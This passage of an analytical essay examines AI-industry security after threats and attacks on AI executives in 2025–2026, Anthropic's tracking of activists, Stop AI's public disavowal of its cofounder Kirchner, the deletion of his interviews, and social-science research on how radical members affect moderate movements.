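### Security after the lockdown

The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 changed the industry's security more visibly than the lockdown had. Fortune (2026) reported that when the suspect reached OpenAI's headquarters, security staff confronted him before the police arrested him. OpenAI kept its offices open that day, with more guards and police outside, and asked staff not to let anyone follow them through the doors.

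Five days later, a man got into Anthropic's lobby the same way, by closely following an employee who had swiped a badge. Ellis, Elinson and Li write in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) that he showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. No one was hurt, and the police did not arrest him. He may have been making a threat or sincerely trying to pass on a warning, and a guard has only seconds to decide which. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children.

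Companies have responded by spending more on guards. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* quotes Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at United Security, describing "a clear uptick" in demand, though his firm sells protection. Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his salary, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). Most of that spending was probably unrelated to the lockdown, which came in late November. Lin also reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026, which is better evidence of how frightening the job has become than of how dangerous it is.

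Office security guards earn much less. In September 2026, guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. At that rate, the cost of protecting Amodei for a year would pay about 60 full-time guards. Anthropic responded to the strike vote by telling employees it was best to work from home. Unlike executives, who can hire bodyguards, junior engineers and receptionists depend on the office guards for protection.

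### Anthropic and the monitoring of activists

On 10 September 2026, the technology news site Cybernews published *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The article reported a serious accusation from *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an investigation published the day before in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. The evidence was a job advertisement and a podcast from 2025.

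The advertisement, for an intelligence specialist earning $180,000 to $230,000, listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the global threats the specialist would track and investigate. In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, a company that sends alerts about developing risks, gave Anthropic an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward, so the security team took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another Anthropic security manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management".

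This falls far short of predicting crime. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) notes that nothing in the podcast shows Anthropic investigating individual protesters or reporting them to the police, and that there is no evidence it used its AI model, Claude, to watch the protest. Knowing when a march will start is similar to checking the traffic. Even so, a company that lists a lawful activity alongside crime and hostile governments should expect activists to take it personally.

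Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish report, says the company rejects the allegations. Anthropic gave its fullest explanation earlier, in July, when it told the Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process." It said this process let it notice escalation early. The Journal also reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

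Conduct is the right thing to track, and those earlier files suggest that the process sometimes finds the right people. But Anthropic has not disclosed the most important number, which is how many people it has tracked who never did anything. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the list is short and careful or includes a large share of the people who have shouted at its building.

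Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, the company told officers that the man was going to kill everyone at Anthropic but did not give them the conversation. Police did not arrest him, and he later said that he had been joking. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine reports to the police in 2026 over threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of the reports were about conversations with Claude, and in those cases Anthropic gave police information identifying the users, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

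Officers who are given a name but not what the person said know whom to look for but can't judge whether the threat was serious. San Francisco police were in roughly this position with Kirchner. A company that thinks a threat is serious enough to report should also give the police the relevant messages. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent may be liable if someone does attack. He expected AI companies to report more people as they become "more hated", including some they should not report.

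Broad suspicion of protesters is unfair, and large protests also make it impractical. In 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race went from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI's and xAI's. One of its organisers called it the largest AI safety protest in American history, and Reichstadter took part, as Futurism reported. The court order gave OpenAI's guards an obvious reason to know his face, but they had no comparable reason to know the other marchers' faces.

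Companies also have a selfish reason to be careful. The alarm on 21 November very probably came from Stop AI's own members, and no monitoring system is known to have flagged Kirchner first. An activist who expects to end up in a file herself if she calls a company's security team may wait another day before calling. AI companies could publish a phone number for such warnings, have a person answer it, and promise not to open a file on the caller.

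## Disavowing a founder in public

By Saturday 22 November 2025, Stop AI had told the police and several AI companies that Kirchner was missing and might be dangerous. That day it also posted a statement on X, where reporters, other campaigners, OpenAI's staff and perhaps Kirchner himself would read it. The staff mainly needed to know whether it was safe to go to work on Monday, and Stop AI needed to make clear that it would have no part in an attack. Kirchner was not there to answer what the group wrote about him, and his friends wanted him to come home.

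### The statement of 22 November

Stop AI's first sentence stated both its commitment to nonviolence and its aim of a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. The commitment belonged at the top because many readers were hearing of the group for the first time. Mentioning the ban didn't help anyone in danger, and it made an emergency warning sound slightly promotional.

The group then identified Kirchner as "one of our members", without mentioning that he had cofounded it. Morgan reports that Ellen similarly wrote on X about "an early activist at Stop AI". Someone who knew nothing else would have pictured an ordinary volunteer. Reporters soon revealed that he was a cofounder, so the omission gained the group very little. Calling him "our cofounder" would have been franker and probably more convincing, because it is harder for a group to condemn a founder than a volunteer.

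Naming him was a serious step because it permanently attached an unproved assault allegation to his name. But WIRED had already quoted his post on X and an old press release, which made him easy to identify. The name was also useful to people the group had not warned privately, such as staff at smaller AI companies or an activist who might have offered him a bed. Stop AI was right to name him, but only because he had disappeared and might have been dangerous. If he had still been answering his phone, the group could have announced the expulsion without naming him.

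Stop AI described the assault as a fact, presumably because, by its account, Kirchner had accepted responsibility. But he had not yet said so in public, so the group was publishing an admission on his behalf. Writing that a member had reported an assault would have warned people just as well. The group was more careful with Hall, whom it did not name, leaving him to decide whether to speak to reporters.

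Stop AI also wrote of Kirchner's "volatile, erratic behavior" without an example. Ten days later a San Francisco Standard headline, which Techdirt quoted, used the word "volatile" and treated the disputed death threats as established. A plain description of what Kirchner had done that week would have been more useful to a security guard and sounded less like a verdict on his character. Stop AI at least did not diagnose him. Ellen wrote that he had had "a mental health crisis", which no doctor is known to have confirmed.

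The most damaging sentence described the victim's fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI companies' employees. It was accurate, but the group didn't say until two paragraphs later that it had not believed he had a weapon or any means of getting one. City Journal misreported this fear as an attempt to buy a weapon. Careless reading was mostly to blame, but the group should have put the two facts side by side, because frightened people read carelessly.

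Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms". It condemned his actions rather than the man, which left him some dignity. Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt that declarations of nonviolence from Stop AI and PauseAI were necessary but that "stronger condemnation" was needed. Stop AI's wording could hardly have been stronger, but it could have done more by also repudiating Reichstadter's 2024 post about a bullet. That would have shown that its rule applied to more than the member who had just embarrassed it.

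Stop AI made its disavowal more believable by saying that it had refused Kirchner the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. But it gave no dates, so readers could not tell that members had first called the police on Monday, four days before the lockdown. That early call was probably the best evidence that the group had taken the danger seriously before reporters were watching.

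In the most useful part of its statement, Stop AI said when members had last been in contact with Kirchner and admitted how little they knew about where he was or what he intended. A security team could use this information, and it was fair to him. Stop AI wrote that it had not considered him an immediate threat, but that he might now be "a danger to himself or others". The two claims are consistent because he had disappeared in between.

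Stop AI said it was publishing the statement to inform anyone else who might be affected, but it didn't explain what they should do. It didn't describe the cofounder or advise people to call the police instead of approaching him. One more sentence could have helped protect both OpenAI employees and him.

### The message to Kirchner

Stop AI also wrote to Kirchner directly, saying that it cared about him and asking him to let it know he was okay. It said that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The message ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." The Effective Altruism Forum's copy presents this message as a continuation of the statement, while Techdirt describes it as a separate tweet. Both were public, but the slogan is more jarring at the end of a safety warning than at the end of a note to a friend.

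One commenter on the forum called the last two sentences "really inappropriate" because hundreds of people were anxious that the group's cofounder might attack them. The statement came out the day after the lockdown, but Kirchner was still missing, so they still had reason to be anxious. The commenter was right. Supporters would have recognised the two sentences as a rallying cry, and probably a dig at PauseAI, but an OpenAI employee who had just been told to take off her badge could easily have heard them as a threat.

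More charitably, the group may have meant its promise of victory to give hope to Kirchner, who had reportedly despaired at how slowly the campaign was going. Even so, it could have left the slogan out and told him later.

The remark about a line started a separate argument. The same commenter didn't know what Stop AI meant by it and insisted that Kirchner's work on AI had to be over. Someone complained in reply that Stop AI did not seem to agree. Another commenter suggested that the group presumably meant he "hadn't actually harmed someone in real life yet". That reading overlooks Hall, who had gone to hospital.

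More likely, the group meant that everything Kirchner had done could still be put right. That was worth telling him, because a man who thinks his life is already ruined has less reason to hold back, and Stop AI had just made public the worst thing he had allegedly done. But the wording was vague enough for Hall to feel slighted and for outsiders to think that Kirchner might soon be organising protests again. The group could have given him something to do next by writing that he could not return to Stop AI, but that someone would meet him, find him a lawyer and go with him to deal with the missed hearing.

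He may never have seen the message, since he had left his phone and laptop behind. SFGATE reported that Hall searched for him for a long time, which suggests the concern in the message was sincere.

### PauseAI US and John Sherman

PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence "categorically", then spent most of its statement explaining that it was a separate organisation with stricter rules. It also disclosed that it had organised a protest with Kirchner in February 2024. A reporter would have found this anyway, and leaving it out would have made the denial look much worse.

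The statement protected PauseAI US well, whose volunteers had done nothing wrong and whose name is easy to confuse with Stop AI's. It did less for anyone else. It gave possible targets no new information, understandably, since PauseAI US probably had none, and it neither addressed Kirchner nor expressed concern for his safety. It also discussed chaining doors alongside a threat to hurt people. Stop AI's remaining members had blocked doors but had also just reported a friend to the police, and they deserved a clearer distinction between the two.

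John Sherman, who hosts the *For Humanity* podcast and had interviewed Kirchner, publicly wrote to him, "Sam, do not do anything violent. Please." He added that violence would "fail miserably" and have terrible consequences for the movement. An appeal from somebody Kirchner knew had a better chance of reaching him than an organisation's press statement. But Sherman argued mostly that violence wouldn't work, and Kirchner had reportedly concluded that peaceful methods were failing too.

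Sherman was also an awkward person to make the appeal. Transformer reports that earlier in 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired him as director of public engagement and quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to AI's risks. People can change their minds, and someone who has talked that way may understand an angry activist better than most. But he would have been more persuasive if he had told Kirchner that his own remark was wrong.

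### The deleted interviews

After Kirchner disappeared, Sherman took down two recordings from YouTube and the podcast platforms. One was the October 2024 episode, "Go to Jail to Stop AI", in which Kirchner dismissed criminal records. The other was *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 90-minute documentary made with Stop AI, which had been viewed about 60,000 times since December 2024. Weiss-Blatt had downloaded the episode before Sherman removed it and kept a copy of the film.

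It is unclear why Sherman removed the old interviews, but there are decent reasons to do so. A host may not want to keep introducing new listeners to a man who says he is willing to die, particularly when another frightened young person might admire him. Kirchner was also missing and could not ask anyone to take the interviews down.

But the recordings were deleted too late to undo whatever harm they had done, and the copies were left with Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement. Weiss-Blatt can quote the most alarming lines, and most people can't check the context. This affected Elmore as well as Kirchner. In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that the film showed Elmore urging activists to understand how little time was left before possible extinction, but acknowledged that Elmore was "never advocating violence". Readers could no longer simply watch the film to judge Elmore's words in context.

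The recordings might also help Kirchner. His friends say he publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and long interviews about going to jail are an obvious place to check. Researchers could also compare how he talked in 2024 with what people reported a year later. Removing the recordings hides this evidence along with the embarrassing parts.

Sherman could have stopped promoting the recordings and earning money from them, removed them from search results, and left them available by direct link. A short note at the start could have explained what had happened since and stated that the host rejected violence. Permanent removal makes more sense for a recording that contains instructions for an attack or someone's home address, and these recordings are not known to have contained either.

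### How the episode followed the movement

On 4 December, a Politico newsletter ran the headline "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate". The quotation marks show that the word was someone else's, but readers tend to remember the adjective without its source. The headline also applied it to the whole group, most of whom had spent the previous two weeks looking for a missing friend.

City Journal, which was hostile to Stop AI, called Kirchner a would-be assassin and thought the group's rhetoric had helped to make him one. But it wrote that the only thing missing from the recipe for an assassin was a circle of friends willing to look the other way, and it gave the group credit for publicising his disappearance and going to the police.

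After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Weiss-Blatt cited the November lockdown as one of the warning signs and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. Elmore, who had just been asked to account for a stranger's alleged crime, told Goldman that her group was being "smeared". She expected people to learn eventually that the movement was not all the same.

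Stop AI posted its own reply on 14 April, saying that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". The reply was clumsily worded. "Always" needed a qualification, because five months earlier the group had announced that one of its founders had assaulted a member. Mentioning the two removals together also invited readers to assume that they had similar causes. The group should have said whether Reichstadter's removal was related to violence and, if so, how.

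Reichstadter was still publicly linked to Stop AI after the separation. In May 2026, when he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against AI and the war with Iran, Democracy Now!'s *Meet Guido Reichstadter, the Marine Veteran Who Scaled D.C. Bridge* (2026) introduced him as the founder of Stop AI and did not mention that he had left. He called on people to withdraw their cooperation "nonviolently", so the association did the group no harm, but it shows how little control a small group has over who represents it.

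By July, journalists were using Kirchner's story to introduce stories about other people. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's article, which went from Kirchner's sit-ins to activists who would stop AI "by any means necessary". The article's examples were the attack on Altman's home and the 13 shots fired at an Indianapolis councilman's house by someone who left a note that read "no data centers". But people oppose data centers for many reasons that have nothing to do with extinction.

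Two days after the Journal's article, *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence* (Worrall, 2026) appeared on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. The post was about "Human Extinction Radicals", and its headline was a version of Kirchner's reported remark. Hall had remembered Kirchner saying that the ship had sailed "for me". Omitting those two words makes Kirchner's own loss of faith in nonviolence sound like a movement's policy.

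Admirers of violence can damage a nonviolent group's reputation as much as its critics can. One Slashdot commenter wanted to raise money for the legal bills of the man accused of attacking Altman's home, and recommended Stop AI and PauseAI to readers who were "the nonviolent type". Both groups had condemned the attack three months earlier, but the commenter either hadn't noticed or didn't care, and presented them as a milder way to support the same cause.

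### Research on extreme members and moderate groups

Sociologists call a movement's more extreme wing its *radical flank*. It can hurt the moderates by making the whole cause look dangerous, or help them look more reasonable. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but the researchers varied how a second group in the movement behaved. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

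A study of real protests supports the same conclusion. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that month could explain part of the rise.

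These results are mildly reassuring for PauseAI, which is a separate organisation with stricter rules. But the contrast with Stop AI only helps PauseAI if people know that there are two groups. The participants in the experiments had just read descriptions of both, whereas most Americans have probably heard of neither, and the names are easy to confuse. PauseAI US therefore had good reason to explain the difference at such length, even if its explanation was rather self-absorbed.

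For Stop AI, the more relevant evidence is about how bad behaviour affects the group responsible. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which people read about protesters who used tactics such as blocking motorways or vandalising property. Support for the protesters' movement fell in all six, and support for their cause fell in five. People also identified less with these protesters. Stop AI deliberately uses tactics close to some of these, so expelling Kirchner could not solve all of its reputation problems.

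None of these three studies tested whether condemning the extremists helps. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on news about Islamic State, *"Muslims Are Not Terrorists"* (2017), in which Christian von Sikorski and colleagues found that reports made readers more afraid, and through that fear more hostile to Muslims, when they did not distinguish terrorists from other Muslims. Reports that drew the distinction did not have the same effect. Readers may trust a disavowal less than a journalist's report, because the people making it have an obvious interest in drawing the distinction.

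Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Emily Falk (2018) tested a series of short videos on Americans to see which made them less likely to blame all Muslims for attacks by a few. Many of the videos failed. The most successful one pointed out that people don't blame all white Americans or all Christians for the crimes of individuals. PauseAI could argue similarly by asking its critics whether they hold every AI enthusiast responsible for the threats a few have sent to AI's opponents.

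Stop AI can't use that argument so easily. There are nearly two billion Muslims, most of them born into the religion, and they have no say over who joins Islamic State. Stop AI had about twenty members, and until that November it was sending Kirchner out to speak for it.
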